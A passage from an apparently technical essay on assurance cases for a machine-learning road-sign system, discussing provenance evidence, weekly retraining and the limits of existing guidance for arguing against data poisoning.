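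Provenance evidence can still strengthen the safety case by linking its parts. Suppose a reviewer reports that snapshot 3e05 meets the accuracy requirement, and a tester reports that release 8d17 passed. The assessor needs to know that 8d17 was trained on the snapshot the reviewer examined, and that the vehicles will receive the file the tester tested. Hashes, signatures and attestations can establish both links. Paterson and colleagues suggest that developers may need separate confidence arguments for the documents a case relies on, and provenance evidence would fit well in those arguments.

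Weekly retraining means the assurance case takes a lot of work to maintain. The description of the signing system may stay valid for months, but a review of last week's snapshot provides little evidence about a million new images. The company can keep the argument's structure and regenerate the evidence for each release: the verification logs, rejected records, screening results, list of inputs and test scores. It should repeat the isolation tests whenever the training platform changes. If any result is missing, the release manager should treat the claim it supports as unproven for that week, even if the previous release passed.

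The AMLAS road-sign case is a worked example, not the approved case for a product on the road. The NSA, NIST and ETSI documents give recommendations or requirements, and Tan and colleagues describe an evaluation they have yet to carry out. None of these shows an assessor accepting signatures and lineage as evidence against poisoning. The sign company will therefore have to use its own tests to justify each link between its evidence and its claims.
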